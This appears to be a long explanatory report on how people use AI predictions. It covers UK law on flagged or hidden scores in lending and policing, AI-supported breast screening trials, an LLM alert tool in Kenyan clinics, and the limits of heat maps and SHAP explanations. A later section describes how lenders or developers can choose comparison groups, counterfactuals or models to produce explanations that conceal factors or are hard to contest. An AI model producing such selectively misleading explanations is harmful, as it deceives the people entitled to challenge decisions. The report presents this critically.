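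West Yorkshire Police, for example, use Corvus IOM Case, which scores a person's likelihood of reoffending and sorts the scores into low, medium and high. The force uses the scores to support decisions, and recognises in its policy that women's offending follows different patterns from men's, often connected with violence against them. A model trained mainly on men's records could misjudge women's risk. *Bridges* suggests that before hiding or flagging uncertain scores, the force should find out how often women's scores would be affected and whether officers would treat those women differently as a result.

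The duty applies more clearly to police officers than to the judge in Sargeant and colleagues' example. The Equality Act exempts judicial functions from both section 149 and the ban on discrimination in public functions, so a flagged score would be easier to challenge if a police force used it than if a sentencing court did.

Administrative law may add a further duty. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. Huq starts from a 1970s dispute over grammar schools in Tameside. A minister had ordered the local council to abandon its plan to keep selective schools, but he had not established whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' cooperation. Lord Diplock considered that the minister had not adequately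 informed himself.

No court decision that Huq cites goes that far, and the standard is lenient. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Still, a yellow flag warns the official that the prediction may be unreliable, so the official would find it harder to explain why they didn't ask for more information. A blank doesn't give the official that warning, although the police force that set the threshold knows why the prediction was withheld.

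### Why lenders have a reason to add a human

Data protection law treats a decision very differently if a person takes a real part in it. Until recently, the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, banned solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with three exceptions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may make most of these decisions if they tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply to earlier decisions.

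The safeguards apply only when there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has proposed a demanding test for human involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), published on 31 March 2026. Reviewers should have the training to understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. They should do this for every decision, and organisations should record what they did. Occasional spot-checks are not enough, and designing the system does not count as involvement. The ICO gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application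 as an example of a significant effect.

In the lending example, the 200 applicants inside the band are probably less difficult under this test than the other 800. If the lender hides the predictions for the 200, an officer decides each of those cases. The other 800 predictions appear without a warning, and an officer who simply clicks through them may not be meaningfully involved. The lender could not rely on its careful work on the 200 to avoid the safeguards for the 800. Sargeant and colleagues raise this as a weakness of hiding predictions, but it also applies to flagging, which leaves the same 800 cases without a warning.

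The guidance is still a draft. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May, and its *Technology* page gives winter 2026 for the final version. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's report on online advertising published on 13 November, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The draft also leaves out law enforcement. Sargeant and colleagues analyse reoffending predictions under the UK GDPR, but the police mostly handle data about suspects and offenders under separate provisions of the Data Protection Act 2018. Those provisions use the same test of meaningful involvement, but cover only decisions with adverse effects. A force may also omit the safeguards where necessary for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that a person reconsiders the decision, with meaningful involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

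These rules give lenders an incentive to involve a person in refusals. Suppose two banks have the same prediction about an applicant. The first refuses the applicant automatically, so it must provide the four safeguards. The second shows the prediction to an officer with a yellow flag, and the officer refuses. If the officer's involvement was meaningful, the applicant has no right to any of the four safeguards under these rules. In its recruitment advice, *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO presents this as a choice for employers, who can either involve a person consistently or automate the decision and provide the safeguards.

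That is a fair reading of the statute, and a careful officer may protect applicants better than a right to complain afterwards. But the second bank's officer may also refuse people the model expected to repay. If those refusals fall more heavily on minority applicants, adding the officer has let the bank avoid the data protection safeguards but exposed it to a claim under the Equality Act. Sargeant and colleagues describe the two frameworks as being in tension.

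The applicant may also struggle to bring that claim. The right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" now applies only to decisions covered by the rules on solely automated processing. Someone refused by the second bank's officer might never learn that the model had predicted in their favour or that the software had flagged the prediction. Only the bank would hold the figures for each group. Sargeant and colleagues want organisations to log the entropy, whether the software intervened, and whether and why the person agreed with the prediction. Such records matter more because, according to evidence reported in the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

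Responsibility is also unevenly divided between the lender and the company that built the model. The developer may have caused the poor calibration, but the applicant deals with the lender, which chose the threshold and would have to justify it. The parliamentary report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026) criticises large developers' freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks. The committee calls for an AI bill and a new regulator, and wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent the harm.

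### Whether the flag is really better

The legal case against hiding predictions depends heavily on the claim that unaided human review puts people at a disadvantage. A longer wait for a loan is clearly a disadvantage, but it is less obvious that applicants lose by having a person decide without an algorithm. Sargeant and colleagues themselves describe the unaided human decision as the constitutional and procedural baseline in criminal justice, and data protection law lists human intervention among its safeguards. An offender would have to persuade a court that the traditional form of judgment had put them at a disadvantage.

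The hidden predictions may also be of little use. Inside the band, the answer a calibrated model rates more likely is right 50% to 68% of the time. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan experiment, seeing the exact probability did not clearly improve the specialists' decisions. If the model is miscalibrated for a group, its predictions about that group could mislead the officer.

The size of any disadvantage depends on what officers decide. Suppose they would approve 45 of the 80 minority applicants without seeing a prediction, and 35 if they saw a flagged one. If the ten additional borrowers would repay, hiding the predictions helps the group, apart from the delay. Sargeant and colleagues accept that the effect of unaided sentencing depends on how good the judge's own decisions are. The same reasoning applies to loan officers, although the paper treats the separate process as a legal detriment in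 itself.

The case for flags also depends on people using warnings well. In 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office suggested putting a confidence score beside each output to help human reviewers, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required written warnings for risk scores in *State v. Loomis*.

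A recent experiment offers little support for this assumption. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people to answer eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that answered four of them incorrectly. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step in the reasoning, and a fourth saw doubtful words shaded in red.

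None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The bar, the display closest to a yellow flag, made people less confident in their own answers but no more likely to agree with the model. Shading individual words made them agree with it more. People who saw a score for each step made fewer web searches and checked fewer of the links provided, so the display seems to have partly replaced the checking it was meant to encourage.

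A loan officer might respond differently. The participants were answering questions that most laypeople could not answer, while an officer can reread the file and has experience with similar borrowers. The bar also appeared on every answer, and a flag that appears only on doubtful cases may stand out more. The evidence is mixed, as Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier studies in which showing uncertainty made people slow down and rely less on a model, sometimes with better results.

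The experiments on withholding predictions do not settle the comparison either. Results from the wildlife photograph experiment favour hiding a doubtful prediction, but hiding predictions did not reduce missed treatments in the hospital study. The clinicians never saw a doubtful prediction with a warning attached, so the hospital study did not test whether a flag would have worked better.

On this evidence, Sargeant and colleagues are right that, before a lender has any results, it could more easily defend flagging an uncertain prediction than hiding it. A flag gives the officer more information and avoids a separate, slower process. That advantage could disappear once the lender has data on its own decisions. The study they most want, of whether officers override flagged predictions at different rates for different groups, would show whether flagging remains easier to defend.

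A lender could run this study itself by randomly assigning applications inside the band to a flag, a hidden prediction or an ordinary display, then comparing approvals, waiting times and later defaults across the three groups. It would also have to approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, to find out whether they would have repaid.

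## Showing the model only when it finds something: breast screening and Kenyan clinics

A hospital that withholds only uncertain predictions still shows its clinicians the confident ones, including confident predictions that nothing is wrong. An alarm-only display shows a prediction only when the model finds a possible problem. This lets clinicians focus on the cases that seem to need attention, but they have to decide how to interpret a case without an alarm. Researchers have tested systems close to this design on a large scale in breast screening in Sweden and Germany and in primary care clinics in Kenya, though each of the three also gives the clinician some sign that a case looks normal.

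### Two rules for reading mammograms

Screening programmes invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and recall those with suspicious images for further tests. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. Only about five or six in every 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal images. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

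The Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used a program called Transpara to decide how many radiologists would read each scan. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the rule in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. Transpara scores each scan from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans expected at each level. The table shows what happened at each score, and how many cancers radiologists found among roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

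| Score | Radiologists reading the scan | Marks on suspicious areas | Scans | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 |

Radiologists could see the score from the start, in their worklist and beside the image. They first read each scan without the marks, then turned the marks on. Transpara also labelled roughly the highest-scoring 1% of scans "extra high risk", and radiologists were instructed to recall women with this label unless the finding was obviously false.

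In the German study, PRAIM, whether the radiologist saw an alert depended on what they had already decided. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a program called Vara MG, which gives each scan a score between 0 and 1 and applies two cut-offs. The lower one is set so that about 60% of scans are tagged "normal" in the worklist before anyone reads them. The upper one picks out the most suspicious 1.5%. For these scans, a "safety net" alert appears only if the radiologist calls the scan unsuspicious. It outlines the suspicious area, and the radiologist must accept or reject it. The remaining scans, nearly two-fifths of the total, get neither a tag nor an alert.

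Both teams considered automation bias and decided to make some use of it. Lång and colleagues wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. In PRAIM, the alert comes after the radiologist's judgement, which limits automation bias for suspicious scans. The "normal" tag comes before that judgement, and Eisemann and colleagues suggest it may reduce needless recalls by exploiting the same bias.

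### Cancers found and cancers missed

MASAI enrolled 105,934 women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each scan to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to choose which group's scans to read, so they knew the group. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

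| MASAI result | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers at screening, with almost no increase in false positives. The trial mainly tested whether they would miss more cancers, measured by the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI support, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading therefore met the standard, but the trial did not establish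 that it reduces interval cancers.

Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference of 11. Random assignment should have made the two groups alike, yet doctors found about 65 more cancers in the AI group over the whole period. Unless this difference is due to chance, the extra cancers must be ones that standard screening would have found in a later round or that would never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer exposes a woman to treatment she does not need. It is somewhat reassuring that Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, early growths confined to the milk ducts that are especially likely to be harmless. Results from later screening rounds should help show whether the extra cancers were harmless or just found earlier.

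Readings fell by 44% because about nine in ten scans had only one reader. Lång and colleagues estimated from the first 80,000 women that the rule would save one radiologist 4.6 months of reading, but they did not time the radiologists. The trial changed the number of readers, the scores on the screen and the marks on the image together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the benefit. All the readings took place at a single centre, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience.

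PRAIM was larger, with 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023, but it was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the viewer with AI support, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged scans in that viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. As a result, 59% of scans in the AI group were tagged normal, compared with 53% in the control group.

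Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. They gave most weight to scans that had a similar chance of being in either group, given who read them and whether they carried the tag.

| PRAIM result per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
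| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, cancer detection was 17.6% higher in the AI group (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The conclusion that AI support did not increase recalls depends entirely on the adjustment, since the unadjusted recall rate was clearly higher in the AI group. Other statistical methods gave similar results, but no method can fully correct for unrecorded reasons for choosing a viewer. Stefan Bunk, the study's second author, is chief technology officer of Vara, which sells the program. Vara's *PRAIM* says that 40% of Germany's national screening centres use the company's AI.

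Eisemann and colleagues left interval cancers to a follow-up after two to three years. They also did not measure a reduction in workload, because two radiologists still read every scan. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others, but normal scans are probably quicker to read anyway, and the study had no reading times for the control group. The paper's figure of 57% less reading was calculated as if no radiologist read the scans tagged normal. In that calculation, detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group.

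The safety net's own results are easier to interpret. In the AI group, 3,959 scans triggered it. Radiologists had already called many of these suspicious, so they saw only 2,233 alerts. They accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be too strong, because the second radiologist could have caught some of them.

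### Three colours in a Nairobi clinic

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of academic training and a supervised internship and often has no senior colleague to consult. In February 2024, Penda added an assistant called AI Consult to its electronic records. An officer could click a button, choose a topic such as patient management, and receive comments on the visit from a large language model.

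Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that officers used this version in only about 60% of visits. OpenAI, which supplies the language model, attributes the limited uptake in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) to officers having to interrupt the consultation and ask for help. A more basic problem is that an officer who hasn't noticed a mistake has little reason to ask about it. Even when officers did ask, they often ignored correct advice.

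The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background. Whenever an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to the model, GPT-4o. The model returns one of three colours, with a reason and a suggested action:

- Green means that the model found no problem, and the officer sees a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the officer can open the message or ignore it.
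- Red means a possible danger to the patient. A pop-up appears, and the officer must view and acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

The mammography programs use a numerical cut-off to turn a score into an alert, but AI Consult uses written instructions instead. Penda's staff described each colour, with examples, in the model's instructions, and adjusted the wording when the model produced too many or too few alerts. They told the model to count missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, as red. Gaps in the patient's history at first produced so many red alerts that Penda relaxed the standard.

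The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first tried checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and found it awkward to change it.

To test the new version, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits.

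The physicians judged the written record and never saw the patients. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and the fuller explanations alone may have made some of their decisions look better. OpenAI also funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

Clinicians who see too many unhelpful alerts begin to dismiss them without reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. An early test version of AI Consult could cause this. When an officer acknowledged a red alert while still typing, the software treated the click as the end of the entry, checked the unfinished notes and often produced another red alert.

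Even after Penda fixed this, the alerts changed little at first. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. AI Consult also ran in a hidden "shadow mode" for clinicians without the tool, so Penda could compare the two groups. At the start of the study, the share was 35–40% both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those who did not.

Penda then appointed respected colleagues to coach the others, and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from a statistically uncertain 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. Faster software and better instructions for the model probably helped as well, but the alerts alone clearly did not produce the published result.

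Under this measure, a clinician who reads a red alert and has a good reason to reject it counts the same as one who never looked, so pressure to lower the rate could discourage justified disagreement. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient could not keep medicine down. The share of visits in which the first check came back red also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues see this as learning, and it may be, but clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert.

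The later randomised trial suggests that officers still followed the alerts too little. In Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts. They rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases.

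Radiologists also rejected many alerts, but had better reason to. Cancer is so rare in screening that most alerts are false even when the model is accurate. About one in eleven of PRAIM's safety-net alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, and radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts. In MASAI, they recalled only 38.9% of women with extra-high-risk scans, although they were told to recall all but the obvious false positives. Recalling the rest would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 recalled in the AI group. Neither study has reported how many women developed cancer after radiologists rejected their alerts, so we don't yet know how many of the rejections were right.

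Acting on alerts also takes time. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16 minutes with AI Consult and 13 without, but in the later trial it lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), she describes a yellow alert that led her to listen to a baby's heart and find signs of a defect she would have missed. She finds about half of the recommendations helpful.

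### What a clinician can infer when no alert appears

The first design of AI Consult showed nothing when the model found no problem. Officers could not tell whether the check had finished, so they waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added the green tick to show them they could move on.

A tick may also suggest that the decision is right, which is a stronger claim. Korom and colleagues compared the physicians' ratings with the last colour the model gave in each category. Their figures include visits in shadow mode, where the clinician saw no colour.

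| Last colour | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in ordering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

Errors were therefore less likely in visits that ended in green, but the physicians still found a treatment error in a third of them. The colour was no guide to whether the officer had ordered the right tests. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the exact percentages are uncertain. An officer who treats green as approval would still be relying on it too much.

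A low score on a mammogram is much better evidence. In the first part of MASAI, radiologists found one cancer for every 5,000 or so scans with a score of 7 or below. However, this counts only cancers that a single radiologist found while knowing the score was low.

PRAIM offers a rough check on whether such reassurance makes radiologists less watchful. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 among 107,164 such scans in the control group (2.3 per 10,000). Less careful reading could explain the lower rate in the AI group, but so could chance or differences between the radiologists who chose each viewer. If the tag caused the whole gap, radiologists would have missed about 16 cancers in the AI group because of it, far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after an alert.

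A radiologist who relaxes at a "normal" tag is responding to a prediction that is nearly always right. The hospital clinicians who read "the model defers to you" had no such prediction about the patient, and some still missed treatments.

### Why better decisions may not change outcomes

Agweyu and colleagues tested whether AI Consult helped patients as well as improving their records. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

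Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction changed because the two groups drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of patients in the group with the tool and 9% in the group without it. Neither the raw nor the adjusted comparison is evidence of a real difference. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

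Even a tool that prevents many errors may have little effect on treatment failures. Suppose it prevents 72 treatment errors in every 1,000 visits, about the rate in the 2025 study, and that one error in 50 causes a treatment failure within two weeks. It would then prevent one or two of the roughly 20 failures expected per 1,000 patients. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall from 20 to 10. Bilal Mateen, one of them, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

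Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does. Other errors take longer than 14 days to do harm. OpenAI gives the example of an officer who treated a patient's tonsillitis but overlooked anaemia in the blood results until AI Consult flagged it. That patient might have felt better within two weeks even if the anaemia had been missed.

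Patients' behaviour can also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. In the 2025 study, 8% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12% of those who received only appropriate ones. A patient who wants an antibiotic for a cold may be more satisfied with an officer who wrongly prescribes it. If AI Consult discourages such prescriptions, the improvement in care may lead some patients to go elsewhere.

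These explanations assume that decisions actually improved. The family physicians in the randomised trial were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had the tool. But they were again judging records, and the trial found no clear improvement in the specific decisions it tracked, including antibiotic and malaria prescriptions and the diagnosis of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients. The results could reflect a real improvement that was too small to measure in two weeks, or an improvement mainly in how officers wrote up their visits.

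### Who was responsible

In all three systems, a clinician made the final decision. Lång and colleagues describe this as a practical way to meet existing medical and legal requirements, given the uncertainty about letting AI read scans alone. In MASAI, though, the score also determined whether a second radiologist read the scan. If the only radiologist to read a scan with a score of 6 missed a cancer, the mistake would formally be that radiologist's. But the screening programme should answer for its choice not to assign a second radiologist, who might have caught the cancer.

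PRAIM kept both radiologists, and a conference of at least three decided the suspicious cases. Its software recorded whether a radiologist accepted or rejected an alert, which could matter in a malpractice claim. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines and a review of the legal implications before AI replaces one of the radiologists.

Agweyu and colleagues report that Kenyan clinical officers kept full responsibility for their patients' care. OpenAI supplied the model and Penda wrote its instructions. No medical device regulator reviewed the combination, and Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board decided that the product fell outside its remit.

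Two deaths during the 2025 study show how poorly this arrangement can match what the officer knew. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician without the tool. AI Consult was running in shadow mode, so nobody saw its several red alerts recommending closer checks of the heart and lungs. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who had the tool. AI Consult had recommended oxygen, but at that stage red alerts did not always appear on the screen.

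Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable. The first clinician could not act on the alerts because the study hid them, so the study's designers are responsible for any failure to use them. A hospital or clinic that runs a model in shadow mode should decide beforehand whether anyone will look at the model's most urgent warnings. In the infant's case, Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged alerts, so its reviewers could not tell whether the officer had seen the warning.

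## Explaining predictions, and asking for a judgement first

When AI Consult raised an alert in a Kenyan clinic, it showed a reason along with the colour. The officer should then be able to notice when the reason does not fit the patient, and reject the advice. Designers hope that the heat maps and lists of factors shown with many medical and credit models will help people catch errors in the same way. Another way to make people check a prediction is to have them commit to their own answer before they see the model's. In experiments, both methods have often failed when the model was wrong, which is when they are meant to help.

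### A biased model with its reasons on display

By 2023, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration had highlighted the value of explanations, according to Healthcare Dive. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. Several of these researchers later ran the study of withheld predictions with 259 clinicians.

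The 2023 experiment involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged the likelihood of each of three causes, the same three as in the later study. Two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. Six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction, a heat map over the X-ray. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

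Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far each display moved them from that figure.

| What the clinician saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
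| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. The experiment therefore does not rule out a modest benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points worse off than with no AI.

The heat maps did show that the biased models were reacting to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports. To use this, a clinician had to notice that the bright patch lay over bone and then work out that the model was treating a sign of old age as a sign of disease. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Nearly 67% of the participants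 did not know that a model could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive, so most had little reason to look for such a pattern.

### How software makes a heat map or a list of factors

Heat maps are the usual explanation for medical images. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and the most common method, used in 20 of them, was Grad-CAM. It works on neural networks that reduce an image to a stack of coarse grids. Each grid holds high values where the network has detected a particular pattern. For each grid, the software calculates how much the score for pneumonia, say, would rise if the grid's values rose slightly, and uses the average as that grid's weight. The heat at any square is then

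heat = max(0, *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …)

where *A*₁ is the first grid's value at that square and *w*₁ is its weight. With two grids, weights of 0.6 and −0.2, and values of 3 and 1, the heat is 1.6. The software stretches the result over the X-ray and colours it. In many networks the grid is only seven squares by seven, so the patches are large and blurred.

A heat map shows which pixels influenced a model's prediction, but not what the model detected in them. A bright patch over the lower lung could mean that the model has detected pneumonia or that it has misclassified an old scar as pneumonia. The map looks reasonable to the clinician in both cases, because pneumonia could occur there.

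A heat map may also highlight the wrong area. In a 2022 test of seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays, Grad-CAM came closest to the areas that expert radiologists had outlined. But AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that all seven did significantly worse than a second group of radiologists, with an average overlap that was 24% worse. Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, said in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

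For a loan application, the usual explanation is a list of factors with a number beside each. One common method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among the members of a team. Suppose the model gives applicants a 66% chance of repaying on average and gives one applicant 50%. Taking account of only the applicant's low income lowers the average to 60%, and taking account of only the short credit history lowers it to 58%. Income therefore lowers the prediction by 6 points if the software adds it first (66 to 60) and by 8 points if it adds it second (58 to 50). SHAP reports the average, −7 for income. The same calculation gives −9 for credit history, and together they account for the 16-point gap.

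Language models can write their explanations in prose, which is easier to read but harder to check against the model's calculations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes between plausibility, whether an explanation makes sense to people, and faithfulness, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. A fluent paragraph about a patient's fever and cough can be plausible even if the model's answer depended on something else. Even a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong prediction, as the heat maps of the biased models did.

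### Choosing the explanation that suits the provider

The loan calculation depends on whom the bank compares the applicant with. If it uses only people with the same low income, the calculation starts from their average of 60%. Income then contributes nothing, and credit history accounts for the whole 10-point drop to 50%. A bank that would rather not discuss income can therefore leave it out of the explanation by choosing this comparison group, without changing the prediction.

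Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this freedom is unavoidable, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a prediction. They applied four standard methods to one model's prediction about one person, and the methods gave markedly different accounts of which factors mattered. They also examined counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income €10,000 higher. With a common type of model and a German credit dataset that records 20 facts about each borrower, they found more than 100 such explanations for every individual. A lender could give a refused applicant whichever was hardest to contest.

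Even if a regulator required every lender to use the same explanation method, the explanations would still depend on the model. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on a diabetes dataset. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. Both explanations may be correct, since two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. But a developer with several equally accurate models can choose the one whose explanations look best.

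The resulting explanations may reveal little about whether a model works at all. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues compared SHAP explanations from a model that was 96% accurate with those from the same type of model trained on random labels, and found them hard to tell apart.

Bordt and colleagues aim their criticism at situations where the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests, such as a bank and an applicant who wants to contest a refusal. They regard medical diagnosis as partly cooperative, and they do not distinguish between the developer and the organisation using the model, because the two usually want the same thing. But their interests can differ, especially after something goes wrong. A developer that sells a diagnostic tool benefits from explanations that reassure clinicians. After a missed diagnosis, the developer, the hospital and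 the clinician may each want an explanation that attributes the mistake to someone else. If an outside examiner can query the model, Bordt and colleagues advise the examiner to ignore the explanations and test the model's decisions directly.

### What researchers have found since

Ud Din and colleagues' review suggests that the pattern in the 2023 experiment is common. Of 33 studies that directly measured clinicians' trust or confidence, 24 found that explanations raised it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Explanations helped in two of them, did harm in two, had no effect in one and had mixed results in one. In one of the studies where explanations did harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the wrong predictions. Both studies where explanations helped used designs meant to provoke doubt, and one of these presented contrasting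 explanations. About two-thirds of the 51 studies reviewed had ten clinicians or fewer, so these counts are a rough guide.

The review also found that 23 of 34 studies reported better decisions, but some compared AI plus an explanation with no AI, so the prediction alone could have caused the improvement. In one study that separated the two effects, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The gain from adding the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance. Forty-five physicians who used a model with heat maps on live cases in an emergency department did not change their diagnoses.

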